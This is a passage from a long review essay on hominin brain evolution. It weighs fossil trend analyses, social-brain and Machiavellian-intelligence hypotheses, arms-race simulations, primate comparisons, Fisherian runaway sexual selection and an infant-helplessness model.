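The gap between the best two models is only 1.45, which makes the first about twice as well supported as the second. Statisticians usually treat a gap of less than two as too small to decide between them. The evidence for acceleration is better, since the best model is about 18 times as well supported as steady growth. In the best model, half of the expected divergence between species falls in the last 8% of the time since the split from chimpanzees, or about 600,000 years. But these results come from just nine averages, one for each species or subspecies, and two of them are for Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*, whose large brains come at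 the end of the series.

A newer study, *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo* (Hubbe and Harvati, 2026), found almost no support for any directional growth. Hubbe and Harvati measured the outside of the braincase in 57 fossil and 24 recent skulls, and compared six models of change for the lineages leading to Neanderthals and to *Homo sapiens*. A random walk best fitted the main change in shape in both lineages. For overall size, the best model was stasis, in which values vary around a fixed mean, even though braincases clearly became larger between early *Homo* and *Homo heidelbergensis*.

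This odd result probably reflects the small amount of data. Each line had only five or six group averages, and the scoring penalises directional growth for needing an extra parameter. Hubbe and Harvati report that, before the penalty, directional growth fitted better for the changes in shape that follow the trend most clearly. They also accept that bursts of selection may not be detectable with so few groups. Their study is a good reason not to treat gradual selection within *Homo* as proven, but it is weak evidence that selection was absent.

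### How overlapping fossils can give both pauses and acceleration

Gingerich found two pauses in the growth of brain size, while Püschel and colleagues, using many of the same skulls, found that growth accelerated within species. The results conflict less than they appear to, because Püschel and colleagues' model gives each species a single rate of change and so cannot show a pause during only part of a species' existence. *Homo erectus* in Java lived through most of Gingerich's second pause and most of the growth that followed. If its brain stayed the same size for half a million years and then grew, the model would fit one sloping line to the whole period.

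The acceleration depends on comparing early species with late ones. The early species with shallow slopes lived during Gingerich's first pause, and the late species with steep slopes lived during his final phase of growth. Later species would therefore tend to show faster rates even if growth had stopped for a long time in between.

A pooled average can also stay flat while brain size increases in every species it includes. Suppose brains in one region grow from 850 to 950 ml, the fossils there run out, and the next skulls come from another region, where brains also grow from 850 to 950 ml. Brain size has increased by 12% in each population, but the pooled series ends at 950 ml, the size the first population had already reached. This is a real risk for the period of the second pause, when skulls are few and vary widely in size. An Olduvai skull of 1,067 ml is only a few hundred thousand years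 older than one of 700–800 ml from Olorgesailie, in the same part of Africa.

Finally, Gingerich analysed brain volume alone, while Püschel and colleagues analysed it relative to body mass. If bodies shrank while brains stayed the same size, the first measure would show a pause and the second would show growth.

Both analyses show brain size growing slowly before two million years ago and quickly in the last 700,000 years, but they leave open what happened in between. The slow start is a problem for the argument from time intervals, because most of the change from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* seems to have taken place in a small part of the time between them. If so, we can't infer much from the length of the interval about how much selection the change required.

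### Neanderthals, *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis*

Large brains evolved more than once. The 25 Neanderthal skulls in Tattersall and colleagues' compilation average 1,415 ml and range from 1,172 to 1,740 ml. Ten late ones average 1,567 ml, which is higher than the average for Pleistocene *Homo sapiens*. If both species descended from something like *Homo heidelbergensis*, each added roughly 200 to 300 ml after their lines separated. The brain of *Homo erectus* also became larger over time in Java. Tattersall and colleagues infer that the cause must have affected *Homo* across three continents. Late populations exchanged genes, so their brains did not evolve in complete isolation, which weakens this inference a little.

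Other hominins kept small brains, or returned to them. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago and had a brain of 465 to 560 ml. At about the same time, people at Jebel Irhoud in Morocco had brains of 1,375 and 1,467 ml. *Homo floresiensis*, on the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of 426 ml about 100,000 years ago, smaller than the average for *Australopithecus afarensis*. Tattersall and colleagues think both species probably retained small brains from early ancestors. If so, their lineages coexisted with *Homo erectus* and its descendants for a million years or more without any lasting net selection for larger brains.

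Researchers often leave these species out. Gingerich plotted them but excluded them from his calculations. When DeSilva and colleagues added just four skulls from these species, the breaks at 2.1 and 1.5 million years ago merged into what they describe as a single episode of growth. Excluding them is reasonable if the question is how the human brain became large, but it involves hindsight. Following only the branches that ended with large brains will make growth look more regular, and the pressure behind it more widespread, than it was among hominins as a whole.

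### The reported decrease in recent brain size

Many researchers believe that human brains have become smaller since the last Ice Age. Tattersall and colleagues' averages fall from 1,499 ml in the Pleistocene to 1,330 ml today, a drop of 11%. DeSilva and colleagues dated the decrease to the last 3,000 years, whereas earlier estimates put it at 10,000 or 35,000 years ago. They suggest that people could manage with smaller brains once societies stored knowledge outside the individual and made decisions as groups. Smaller bodies are unlikely to be the main explanation, since by one estimate DeSilva and colleagues cite, the loss of about 5 kg in body mass accounts for only 22 ml.

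The reported decrease is 50 times faster than the earlier growth. That comparison is misleading, since rates measured over a few thousand years are normally much higher than rates measured over a million. The decrease is about 1.2 standard deviations in 120 generations, or 0.01 per generation. It would occur if slightly less than 1% of each generation, those with the largest brains, did not reproduce.

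However, the data probably do not show a decrease at that date. Villmoare and Grabowski point out that 578 of the skulls date from the last 100 years, while only 23, from places as far apart as England, Mali and China, cover the critical period between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. Of the 578 recent skulls, 165 belonged to Australian hunter-gatherers, who had not gone through the social changes that are supposed to have shrunk the brain. When they averaged the brain sizes of *Homo sapiens* by century, so that the recent skulls no longer dominated the sample, they found no break near 3,000 years ago and no significant trend over either 30,000 or 300,000 years.

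Their reanalysis is stronger evidence against the date than against the decrease. It averages skulls by century, which gives a single old skull as much weight as hundreds of recent ones, so it could easily miss a moderate decline. The size of any decline also depends on which modern average is used. Published worldwide averages for living people range from about 1,340 to 1,460 ml, so the drop from 1,499 ml would be between 3% and 11%. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles still treated the decrease as real in 2025, and it may well be, but its size and timing are unsettled.

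Brain volume is an unreliable measure of cognition. Across living primates, according to Miller and colleagues, absolute brain volume predicts cognitive ability better than measures that correct for body mass, so it is somewhat useful for comparing species whose brains differ greatly in size. But a skull does not preserve the density of neurons or the connections between them, and these could have changed while volume stayed the same. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* (2020) reports that brain volume fell by about 10%, or one standard deviation, over the last 10,000 years, with no matching decline in culture or technology. If Villmoare and Grabowski are right instead that brain size has been stable for 300,000 years, then symbolic thought and language, which Tattersall and colleagues date to about 100,000 years ago, appeared without a change in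 brain size.

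## Social-brain and Machiavellian-intelligence hypotheses

Skulls show when hominin brains grew, but not why a larger brain's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. One long-standing answer is that hominins needed intelligence to deal with one another. In 1976, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggested that cleverness could evolve through a kind of social chess between members of the same species. Later researchers developed this idea into the social-brain and Machiavellian-intelligence hypotheses, which imply different histories of selection pressure.

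According to the social-brain hypothesis of Robin Dunbar, a psychologist at Oxford, social life becomes harder as groups grow. A group of 20 contains 190 pairs of individuals, each with its own history of friendship or hostility, and a group of 40 contains 780. The anthropologist Stout (2018) explains that if brain size limits group size, anything that enlarges groups also creates selection for larger brains. The pressure then depends on whatever determines group size, such as the danger from predators. An animal could ignore most of its companions, however, so a larger group is not necessarily harder to live in. A 2025 review of ape societies, *How can we use social network analysis to better understand Chimpanzee and Gorilla sociality and communication?*, notes that researchers still do not fully understand why larger groups are socially more complex.

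The Machiavellian-intelligence hypothesis, which Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten popularised in a 1988 book, is about the skill of rivals rather than their number. Individuals get ahead by deceiving others, detecting deception and choosing useful allies. Sharper opponents are harder to trick, so as some individuals become more skilled, competing becomes harder for everyone else.

Many authors do not separate the two hypotheses. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* (2021), for example, uses "Machiavellian" for both the demands of larger groups and more intense competition. But the hypotheses make different predictions if, for example, groups stay at 40 members for half a million years. Dunbar's hypothesis predicts that brains grow until they can cope with a group of 40, and then the pressure for further growth disappears. Under the Machiavellian hypothesis, the pressure can continue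 because rivals have also improved. In moving-optimum terms, group size is an external factor that shifts the optimum, whereas competitors shift each other's optimum by evolving.

The Machiavellian benefit of intelligence depends on being cleverer than one's rivals, whatever the absolute level of ability. An animal that can already open every nut it finds gets no more food by becoming better at opening nuts. But an animal that can outwit half its rivals still gains by outwitting the other half, and if its rivals catch up, it must improve again to regain its lead.

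### Ecological dominance

Rivalry and group living are common among primates, so neither explains why only hominins evolved such large brains. Flinn, Geary and Ward (2005), in *Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races*, also doubt that hominins lived in larger groups than other apes. To explain the difference in brain size, they adopt the biologist Richard Alexander's proposal that hominins became so good at coping with predators, weather and hunger that they turned into "their own principal hostile force of nature". From then on, their main problem was competition with other hominins.

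A species is ecologically dominant in this sense to the extent that selection on it comes from its own members rather than from outside forces. Cold viruses and the fast-growing vine kudzu are very successful, but their evolution still depends mostly on outside forces. A larger share of selection from within the species does not by itself imply that the pressure for intelligence rose. Flinn and colleagues attribute that rise to a feedback loop in which safer hominins lived at higher densities, denser populations competed more intensely, and the resulting intelligence made them safer still.

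They also argue that this arms race was unusually hard to stop. Female guppies prefer males with large, colourful tails, but such tails attract predators, which limits how large and colourful they can become. Hunting parties gain little from extra members beyond a fairly small size. Coalitions, by contrast, can always join into larger alliances against other coalitions. This makes the number of social problems practically unlimited, but the brain tissue needed to solve them still places demands on the body. Crespi, Flinn and Summers (2022), in *Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution*, accept that these demands may have limited brain size in the long run, but suggest that the brain's organisation could have kept improving. If so, the arms race could have continued even while skull growth paused.

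The hypothesis requires ecological dominance to appear before or alongside brain growth, and the fossils fit this reasonably well. Flinn and colleagues date a marked increase in dominance to about 1.8 million years ago, when *Homo erectus* had smaller jaws and teeth, ate more meat, used tools more regularly and spread from Africa into Asia. They admit that the early link between diet and brain growth also fits hunting and foraging hypotheses, but point out that later advances such as spears, about 400,000 years ago, did not coincide with jumps in brain size. This counts slightly against their own account too, since better weapons should also have made hominins more dominant.

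They also took the disappearance of all other hominins as a sign of intense competition for a niche that only one species could occupy. The later discovery of *Homo naledi*, a small-brained species that shared Africa with much larger-brained people, has weakened this argument.

### A model of the arms race

Gavrilets and Vose (2006), in *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence*, simulated populations of 50 to 150 individuals to find out whether an arms race could produce large brains. Each individual inherited a learning ability, which determined how easily it picked up social strategies from others, and a cerebral capacity, which determined how many it could hold. Both traits reduced its chance of surviving to adulthood, to represent the energy use and difficult births that come with a large brain.

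Only males use the strategies, to compete with other males for mates. They occasionally invent new strategies and forget old ones. Each strategy has a value between 0 and 1, and the more valuable ones tend to be more complex. A male learns a strategy faster if he is a good learner, if the strategy is simple and if many others already use it. Once his brain is full, he learns almost nothing more.

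A male's strength, m, is the sum of the values of the strategies he knows. When he meets a rival, only the difference between their strengths matters:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5 × (own m − rival's m)))

Equally strong males each win half their contests. A male whose strength exceeds his rival's by 2 wins 73% of the time, whether their strengths are 2 and 0 or 22 and 20. Winners get more mates, and if the model is set so that an average male gets one mate and a male who always wins gets ten, a male who wins 73% of his contests gets about 3.5.

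This benefit is purely positional. If every male learns the same new strategy, the differences between them stay the same and none gains a mate. But a male who fails to learn it falls behind, so selection still favours the ability to learn. The number of births does not rise either, because females reproduce at a fixed rate. Survival falls, however. In one set of runs, males ended with an average learning ability of 0.33, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 85% of the maximum capacity. According to the model's survival formula, brains like these kill about 10% of the young.

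Gavrilets and Vose ran 40 simulations for each of 243 combinations of settings, always starting with no learning ability and no capacity. Three phases appeared:

- Dormant phase. Learning ability is useless without capacity, and capacity is useless to an individual that cannot learn. A mutation that raises only one of them lowers survival. The population has to wait until both are present together, along with something worth learning. With realistic settings, this takes about 5,000 to 25,000 generations.
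- Cognitive explosion. Males who can learn from others win more contests and leave more offspring. Strategies then spread and accumulate, which makes extra capacity more useful. Both traits reach substantial levels within 5,000 to 10,000 generations, with capacity evolving faster than learning ability.
- Saturation. Brains stop growing, and the traits settle near their final levels.

During the explosion, brains grew to hold more strategies, but the strategies did not become more complex. Although complex strategies gave their users larger advantages, simple ones spread faster because they were easier to learn, and they crowded out the complex ones.

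Gavrilets and Vose attribute the end of the explosion to the costs of large brains. In their simulations, costs did stop learning ability at an intermediate level, where the loss of survival balanced the gain in mates. But capacity usually rose until it approached the maximum the modellers had set. With a maximum of 64, average capacity reached 57.0 if a male who always won could have 20 mates, and 47.5, only a sixth less, if he could have five. The model shows that costs can stop an arms race, but it gives little indication of how large a real brain would be at that point.

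### Whether an arms race makes pressure rise

In the model, selection opposes both traits at first, then strongly favours them, and finally the benefits and costs cancel. A given lead over rivals brings the same advantage at every level of ability, so selection pressure does not rise simply because cleverer rivals are harder to beat.

The pressure rises partly because there is more to learn, but it can also rise because differences between males become larger. Suppose that the average male knows ten strategies, each worth 0.5, and that one standard deviation is one strategy. A male one standard deviation above average will then have about 1.5 mates if his rivals are all average. If the average later rises to 50 strategies and the standard deviation to five, a male one standard deviation above average will have about 4.3 mates. The selection gradient per standard deviation is much steeper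 in the second case, even though the rule for contests is the same.

Under a different rule, in which victory depends on the ratio of the rivals' strengths, the pressure could fall as everyone improves. A lead of 2 would be overwhelming at 4 against 2 but would barely matter at 102 against 100. Nobody knows which rule is closer to competition among hominins. Positional benefit explains why intelligence could remain an advantage as everyone improves, but not whether that advantage grows.

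The model's timing also differs from the fossil record. Gavrilets and Vose set out to explain brain growth that they believed had taken only a couple of hundred thousand years. At 25 years per generation, the explosion in their model takes 125,000 to 250,000 years. Hominin brains grew, with one or more slowdowns, over the last two million years, which is at least eight times as long.

Selection in the model is also far too strong to match the fossil trend directly. One extra strategy of average value gives a male almost 50% more mates, whereas the long-run trend required only about 0.02% more offspring for each standard deviation of brain size. Perhaps social contests mattered much less to hominin reproduction than they do in the simulation. Alternatively, hominins may have spent most of their history near the point where the benefits of a larger brain balanced its disadvantages, so that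 brains could grow only as fast as that point shifted. Gavrilets and Vose note that the disadvantages of large brains create selection for traits that reduce them, such as a smaller gut or more brain growth after birth. Each such change could have restarted the increase in brain size, producing a series of bursts and pauses, although they did not simulate this.

They say their model tests whether the Machiavellian hypothesis is plausible but does not explain why an explosion happened only in the human lineage. The model also treats the drawbacks of larger brains simply. *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) found that arms races failed to sustain human-sized brains in a model with measured energy requirements. Strategies in the Machiavellian model spread by social learning, so *Runaway brain-culture coevolution as a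 reason for larger brains* (2020) treats it as a case of cultural evolution driving brain growth. The model is therefore weak evidence for rivalry in particular.

### Evidence from living primates

The main evidence for the social-brain hypothesis comes from comparing living species. In 1992 Dunbar compared 38 primate genera by their neocortex ratio, the size of the neocortex (the brain's folded outer layer) relative to the rest of the brain. Genera with a higher ratio lived in larger groups. The ratio did not correlate with the share of fruit in the diet or the size of an animal's range. Stout recounts that these results convinced many sceptics that social life was almost solely responsible for primates' large brains.

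Two larger studies in 2017 came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, DeCasien and colleagues found that fruit-eating primates have larger brains than leaf-eaters, after correcting for body size and shared ancestry. Several measures of social life did not help predict brain size. Powell and colleagues, working independently, found effects on brain size of diet, home range and whether a species is active by day or night.

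Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, argued that the usual statistical method partly caused such conflicts. It assumes that a species adapts immediately to a new way of life, but a species that changed its diet recently may still have a brain suited to the old one. In their model, brain size moves gradually towards the best value for a species' present conditions, and past conditions are taken into account. The table compares their results with the earlier ones.

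| Study | Sample | Measure | Factors linked to brain size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunbar, 1992 | 38 genera | Neocortex | Group size |
| DeCasien and colleagues, 2017 | 144 species | Whole brain | Diet |
| Powell and colleagues, 2017 | 99 species | Whole brain | Diet, home range, activity period |
| Grabowski and colleagues, 2022 | 128 species | Whole brain | Diet, mating system, group size |

Grabowski and colleagues' best model explained 31% of the variation that remained after accounting for body mass. Since body mass explains about 80% of the variation in primate brain size, diet and social life together account for only about 6% of the total. Species that switched to eating leaves evolved relatively smaller brains, probably because leaves take a lot of energy to digest. There was less support for the fruit hypothesis, which holds that the challenge of finding fruit made brains larger.

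The primate evidence seems to fit best with a role for both diet and social life. *Why big brains?* (2021) found that all its best-fitting models included measures of diet, but it also found a link between whole-brain volume and two measures of social life. Grabowski and colleagues list nine earlier studies that examined both kinds of factor. Seven found an effect of diet and five found an effect of group size. The subtitle of *Whatever you want* (2019) calls inconsistent results in this field "the rule, not the exception".

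Dunbar still defends the stronger claim. In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, he compared pairs of living species and found a correlation of 0.61 between differences in group size and differences in relative brain size. He objects that the two contrary studies tested constraints on brain size rather than selection for it. On this view, a rich diet lets a species support a large brain, while group life makes a large brain advantageous. The distinction is sensible, since the demands and benefits of a large brain can change separately.

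His evidence for the direction of cause is weaker. He tested six possible causal sequences linking brain size, body size and group size. Only the sequence in which larger groups led to larger brains, and larger brains to larger bodies, was significant (p = 0.028), and it would not pass the usual correction for six tests. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles point out in their critique of such studies that larger brains could also have evolved for other reasons and then allowed animals to live in larger groups.

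Large brains can evidently evolve without a demanding social life. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026) attributes brain size in octopuses, squid and their relatives to ecology. This makes a universal social-brain hypothesis hard to defend, but it does not refute the hypothesis for primates. Using whole-brain volume as the measure is also a problem. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging challenges in primates* (2024) notes that the social and ecological hypotheses both treat it as a good proxy for general cognitive ability. If social skill depends on a few regions, total volume may barely reflect it.

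Comparisons among living primates can identify a likely cause of brain growth, but even a perfect correlation would reveal little about when selection was strong in hominins, or whether that cause acted steadily during the last three million years. Grabowski and colleagues estimated that relative brain size takes about 49 million years (plausibly as few as 23 million) to move halfway to a new optimum. The hominin brain more than tripled in less than a tenth of the central estimate.

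### Evidence from hominins

Each hypothesis makes different demands on the hominin record.

| Hypothesis | What strengthens selection | What can stop brain growth |
|---|---|---|
| Social brain | Larger groups | Brains catch up with group size |
| Machiavellian intelligence | More strategies and more capable rivals | The cost of a larger brain equals its benefit |
| Ecological dominance | Less danger from outside, denser populations | Rising brain costs, or a return of outside dangers |

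A direct test of the social-brain hypothesis would need the sizes of hominin groups at different dates, but groups do not fossilise. Estimating group sizes from skulls, using the relationship between brain size and group size in living primates, would assume the hypothesis being tested.

The nearest substitute is an analysis of 175 hominin skulls dated between 1.9 million and 10,000 years ago. It compared braincase size with the latitude, temperature and parasites at each site, climate variability at the time, and a proxy for population density. Density, climate variability and variation in temperature each helped predict brain size, and density accounted for the most variation not explained by the other measures. From evidence of this kind, Gavrilets (2015) concluded in *Collective action and the collaborative brain* that support for ecological causes is relatively weak.

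This is some of the only evidence for social competition that covers change over time. If density drove brain growth, the pressure probably rose as populations grew. But any two quantities that increase over two million years will correlate, even if neither affects the other. Cleverer hominins could also have found more food and so lived at higher densities. And a dense population contains more people to learn from as well as more rivals, so the result does not distinguish competition from cultural learning.

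Dunbar expects a change near the origin of *Homo*, and so do Flinn and colleagues, who follow Alexander, but their reasons are almost opposite. Dunbar thinks brains grew because early *Homo* moved into open country, where the danger from predators forced it to live in larger groups. Flinn and colleagues think intelligence became so important because predators mattered less. We cannot tell from the dates which explanation is right, since a move into open country and better ways of surviving there would probably have come close together.

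The later acceleration in brain growth is equally hard to attribute to one hypothesis. Püschel and colleagues consider it consistent with feedback between brain size and social life, but also with feedback involving culture, technology or language. Pauses in brain growth do not count strongly against any of the social hypotheses either. Under Dunbar's hypothesis, brain growth can stop whenever groups stop growing. An arms race can stall when the disadvantages become too great, or continue through brain changes that leave no trace in the skull.

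The small-brained species are more of a problem for the idea that an arms race starts by itself. The lineages of *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis* probably kept small brains for a million years or more, which is at least 40,000 generations. In Gavrilets and Vose's model, an explosion usually begins within 25,000 generations, and they expect migration between groups to make it start sooner. These hominins presumably had rivals too. Either extra intelligence must have been less useful to them or the drawbacks of a larger brain must have been too great, and rivalry alone does not explain which.

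## Sexual selection and other runaway processes

Hominins could also have created selection for intelligence by choosing clever mates. As in contests between rivals, the benefit depends on being cleverer than one's competitors. But a mating preference can also be heritable, so it can evolve together with the trait it favours. In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher argued that the preference and the trait could reinforce each other at an accelerating rate. If human intelligence evolved this way, the pressure for it could have risen without any change in climate, diet or group size.

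### Fisher's runaway process

Suppose some peahens prefer long tails, and both the preference and tail length are partly heritable. A peahen with a strong preference tends to mate with a long-tailed male, and their chicks tend to inherit genes for both, so the two sets of genes become correlated across the population. When choosy females make long tails more common, the preference also spreads, even if it doesn't benefit the females who have it.

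Fisher described this only in words. Lande (1981) turned it into a model for species in which males contribute nothing but genes. Mead and Arnold (2004), in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, give its two basic equations:

Δz = ½Gβ

Δy = ½Bβ

Here z is the average male trait and y the average female preference. G is the genetic variance of the trait, B is the genetic covariance between trait and preference, and β is the selection gradient on the trait. The factor of one half appears because selection acts only on males. Selection does not act directly on the preference, which changes only through its genetic covariance with the trait.

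Two forces make up the gradient. Female choice favours a larger trait, while natural selection favours the size that is best for survival. If z is the distance above that size, then

β = by − cz

where b is the strength of sexual selection and c the strength of natural selection. Each time the trait increases by one unit, the preference increases by B/G units. This adds b × B/G to the upward force and c to the downward force. The process accelerates if b × B/G is greater than c and settles if it is smaller. *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition* derives a parallel condition for contests between males, so rivalry can run away too.

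In the following invented example, G is 0.5, b is 0.1 and c is 0.01. The preference starts at one standard deviation, and the trait starts at the best size for survival.

| Genetic covariance (B) | Gradient at the start | After 500 generations | After 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 1.21 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.047 | 0.022 |

The pressure doubles about every 280 generations, or 7,000 years in humans, with the higher covariance and halves every 460 generations with the lower one. Even in the second case, the trait ends up about 17 standard deviations above its best size for survival, which is more than the whole rise in hominin brain size. Sexual selection can therefore produce an extreme trait while the pressure falls throughout.

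Mead and Arnold think that settling may be the more common outcome in nature, because it requires less extreme genetic values. In one of the preference models simulated in *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating*, Lande's conditions did not predict a runaway in any run. The basic model also assumes that a female loses nothing by being choosy. If searching takes time or puts her in danger, selection opposes the preference, and sometimes neither the preference nor the ornament becomes exaggerated. *Runaway Sexual Selection When Female Preferences Are Directly Selected* (Hall, Kirkpatrick and West, 2000) found that a runaway is then less likely but still possible, as long as females with strong preferences usually get the males they prefer.

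The evidence for the genetic link is mixed. *Genetic Variation and Covariation in Male Attractiveness and Female Mating Preferences* reports that fruit-fly genotypes with attractive males tend to have choosy females. But a preference must be heritable to evolve along with the trait, and *Heritability of and Early Environment Effects on Variation in Mating Preferences* estimates the heritability of female preferences in zebra finches at only 0.10, with an error of 0.14.

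Twin studies have found a genetic correlation between intelligence and a preference for intelligent partners. In *Assortative Mating Is a Natural Consequence of Heritable Variation in Preferences*, Harper and Zietsch (2025) simulated a population of 300 individuals who chose mates by heritable preferences for 100 generations. Preferences and traits became correlated even though every couple had the same number of children. The correlation found in twin studies is one of the conditions for runaway selection, but it would also appear if intelligence had brought no reproductive advantage.

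### Miller's case for courtship

In *The Mating Mind* (2000), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that language, art and humour evolved largely as courtship displays. Their survival value is often hard to identify. Like sexual ornaments, they require substantial resources, are conspicuous in courtship and are much more elaborate in one species than in its closest relatives.

In *Precis of 'The mating mind'*, Miller compares human art to the structures that male bowerbirds build from twigs and decorate with flowers and shells. Females inspect several, mate with the builder they choose and raise the young in a separate nest. Miller suggests that cave paintings, and even well-made handaxes, similarly advertised their makers' skill, and that humour showed creativity to partners who were easily bored.

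Miller's argument about language is more quantitative. If a couple talk for two hours a day at three words a second, and conception takes three months, each partner will have spoken about a million words before they conceive a child, which gives the other plenty of opportunity to judge their mind. Miller also observes that adults know about 60,000 words, although Basic English, an artificial language of 850 words, is enough for trade, cooperation and even science textbooks. He infers that most of our vocabulary is for show. The inference is weak, because a precise word can save time or prevent a mistake even when a longer description would do.

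### Runaway selection or an honest signal

Miller proposed in 1993 that a Fisherian runaway tripled the size of the brain, but he later rejected the idea because it predicts large sex differences. If choosy females had driven the process, men should be far more intelligent than women, just as peacocks have far larger tails than peahens. But there is no apparent sex difference in the general factor behind intelligence tests. By Miller's figures, men's brains are about 100 ml larger after correcting for body size, or roughly three quarters of a standard deviation.

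This objection is strong but not conclusive. Men and women share most of the genes that affect the brain, so selection on men alone would also have made women more intelligent. Lande and Arnold (1985) modelled mating preferences and sex differences evolving together for similar reasons. However, if a large, burdensome brain was useful only for male courtship, natural selection should have reduced it in women over two million years.

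Miller's own answer is that both sexes choose. The most desirable men and women pair up, and so do the less desirable ones, which can favour elaborate courtship in both sexes even under lifelong monogamy. Mutual choice explains the similarity between the sexes, but it probably weakens the selection pressure. A monogamous man gains a better partner by being clever, whereas a successful male in Gavrilets and Vose's simulations could gain ten partners. According to *Cultural sexual selection in monogamous human populations*, a runaway can still occur under monogamy if choosiness is strong and natural selection is weak.

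Miller proposed that mental abilities evolved as reliable signals of genetic quality rather than through runaway selection alone. Brain growth depends on about half of our genes, so many different harmful mutations can impair it. A good storyteller is therefore likely to carry fewer of these mutations, and someone who chooses that person as a mate has healthier children. Demanding displays such as music are hard to fake because people in poor condition cannot manage them.

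Unlike runaway selection, honest signalling could exert roughly steady pressure for millions of years. The benefit of choosing a clever mate depends on how much people differ in genetic quality and how well cleverness reveals it. Miller cites an estimate of at least 1.6 new harmful mutations per person per generation, which would constantly renew these differences. The pressure would rise if minds became easier to judge, and Miller thinks language did this by revealing memories, beliefs and plans. But if Tattersall and colleagues are right to date language to about 100,000 years ago, this effect began after the brain had reached its modern size.

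Mead and Arnold warn against treating the two processes as mutually exclusive, because runaway can also occur in models with honest signals. Still, the parallel growth of brains in Africa, Europe and Java is easier to explain without a runaway. Miller himself calls sexual selection a diversifying process that "rarely happens the same way twice". Hominins on three continents could have inherited the same preference from a common ancestor, but separate runaways would probably have exaggerated different traits.

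### Tests of whether intelligence is attractive

Miller argues that ancestral preferences should still be detectable today. In surveys, people rank intelligence among the most desirable traits in a partner, but their stated preferences often don't match whom they find attractive. Driebe, Sidari and colleagues (2021) therefore measured intelligence directly in *Intelligence can be detected but is not found attractive*.

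In their first study, 88 men took eight intelligence tests. The researchers photographed them and filmed them reading vowels, reading difficult newspaper headlines and trying to make an experimenter laugh. Separate groups of women, 179 in all, rated the men's intelligence, humour or attractiveness. The average rating of a man's intelligence correlated at 0.34 with his test results, so the women could detect intelligence to some extent. Those who rated attractiveness found the more intelligent men slightly less appealing as sexual partners. Hearing the men read headlines or tell jokes did not raise intelligent men's ratings more than other men's. The women also did not find the more intelligent men funnier.

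In the second study, 763 students went on three-minute speed dates. They rated each partner's appeal on a seven-point scale right after the date, and took a vocabulary test after all the dates.

| Predictor of appeal | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Measured vocabulary | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.04 |
| Intelligence as rated by the date | 0.30 | 0.26 to 0.34 |
| Funniness as rated by the date | 0.41 | 0.38 to 0.45 |

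Attractiveness was associated with seeming clever but not with higher test scores. PsyPost's *intelligence and emotional competence appear to have little influence* reports that researchers at the University of Graz reached the same conclusion by measuring people's abilities and having them meet in person. The association may partly reflect a halo effect, in which people assume that someone attractive is also clever.

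These results are evidence against a strong preference for intelligence at first sight. They are weaker evidence against Miller's theory of long courtship, since three minutes of conversation is a tiny part of the million words in his theory. The women in the first study rated the men almost identically as short-term and long-term partners, but they had only seen brief clips. Also, the long-run growth of the hominin brain required only about 0.02% more offspring per standard deviation, an advantage too small for any speed-dating study to detect.

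Data on numbers of sexual partners are also inconclusive. Driebe and colleagues cite one study in which verbal intelligence correlated with a measure of partner numbers at 0.23 in women and 0.05 in men. In the UK Biobank, a large British health database, the genetic correlation between men's reasoning ability and their number of partners is −0.18. Contraception has also weakened the link between having partners and having children.

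### Large brains and helpless infants

A runaway can also occur without mate choice. *Extraordinary intelligence and the care of infants* (Piantadosi and Kidd, 2016) proposes that large brains forced hominins to give birth earlier in development, before the infant's head became too big. The newborns were more helpless, so keeping them alive required cleverer parents with still larger brains.

In their model, the chance of surviving birth falls steeply as the newborn's head approaches and exceeds a radius of 5.48 cm. The chance of then surviving childhood is

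e^(−0.4M/I)

where M is the number of months from birth to maturity and I is the parent's intelligence. Doubling the parent's intelligence halves the child's risk of death in any given month. The next table applies their formulas, including their simplification that intelligence equals adult head radius in centimetres. It gives the chance of surviving to adulthood.

| Birth, months after conception | Adult head radius 4.2 cm | Adult head radius 8.4 cm |
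|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44% | 17% |
| 8 | 33% | 55% |

Large heads are an advantage if births are early, but a disadvantage if births are late, when so many infants die in labour. Earlier birth helps large-headed infants but harms small-headed ones. When Piantadosi and Kidd simulated populations of 1,000 individuals for 100 generations, only those that started with large enough brains and early enough births moved towards ever larger brains. The others tended to evolve smaller brains and later births. Something else must therefore have brought hominins to that threshold.

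Past the threshold, the process sustains itself, but the selection pressure need not rise much. In the table, a 1% increase in both intelligence and head size raises survival by 0.38% where heads are smallest and births latest, and by 0.46% where heads are largest and births earliest. The pressure per 1% gain increases by only a fifth while the brain's radius doubles, partly because intelligent parents already lose fewer children.

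The model's timescale is not realistic. In the model, heads reach nearly full size about 20 months after conception, and mutation typically changes the adult head radius by a centimetre in a single generation. Piantadosi and Kidd use the model to show that such a runaway is possible, and stress that the results are sensitive to the parameters.

They tested the underlying connection in 23 genera of non-human primates, using age at weaning as a measure of infant helplessness. Genera that wean later scored higher on a combined measure of intelligence. The rank correlation was 0.62, so in about four out of five pairs of genera, the one that weaned later also scored higher. The relationship remained after they corrected for shared ancestry. Weaning age still predicted intelligence when they controlled for brain volume, but brain volume added almost nothing to the prediction from weaning age.

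This fits their account, but weaning age is a doubtful measure of helplessness. Human foragers usually wean their children earlier than chimpanzees do, although human newborns are much more helpless. Intelligence could also cause late weaning, if clever animals need longer to learn. Piantadosi and Kidd add that infant mortality in California was about half as high among mothers with 13 or more years of education as among those with 11 or fewer. But schooling is only loosely related to inherited ability, and it often goes with wealth.

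### Timing in hominins

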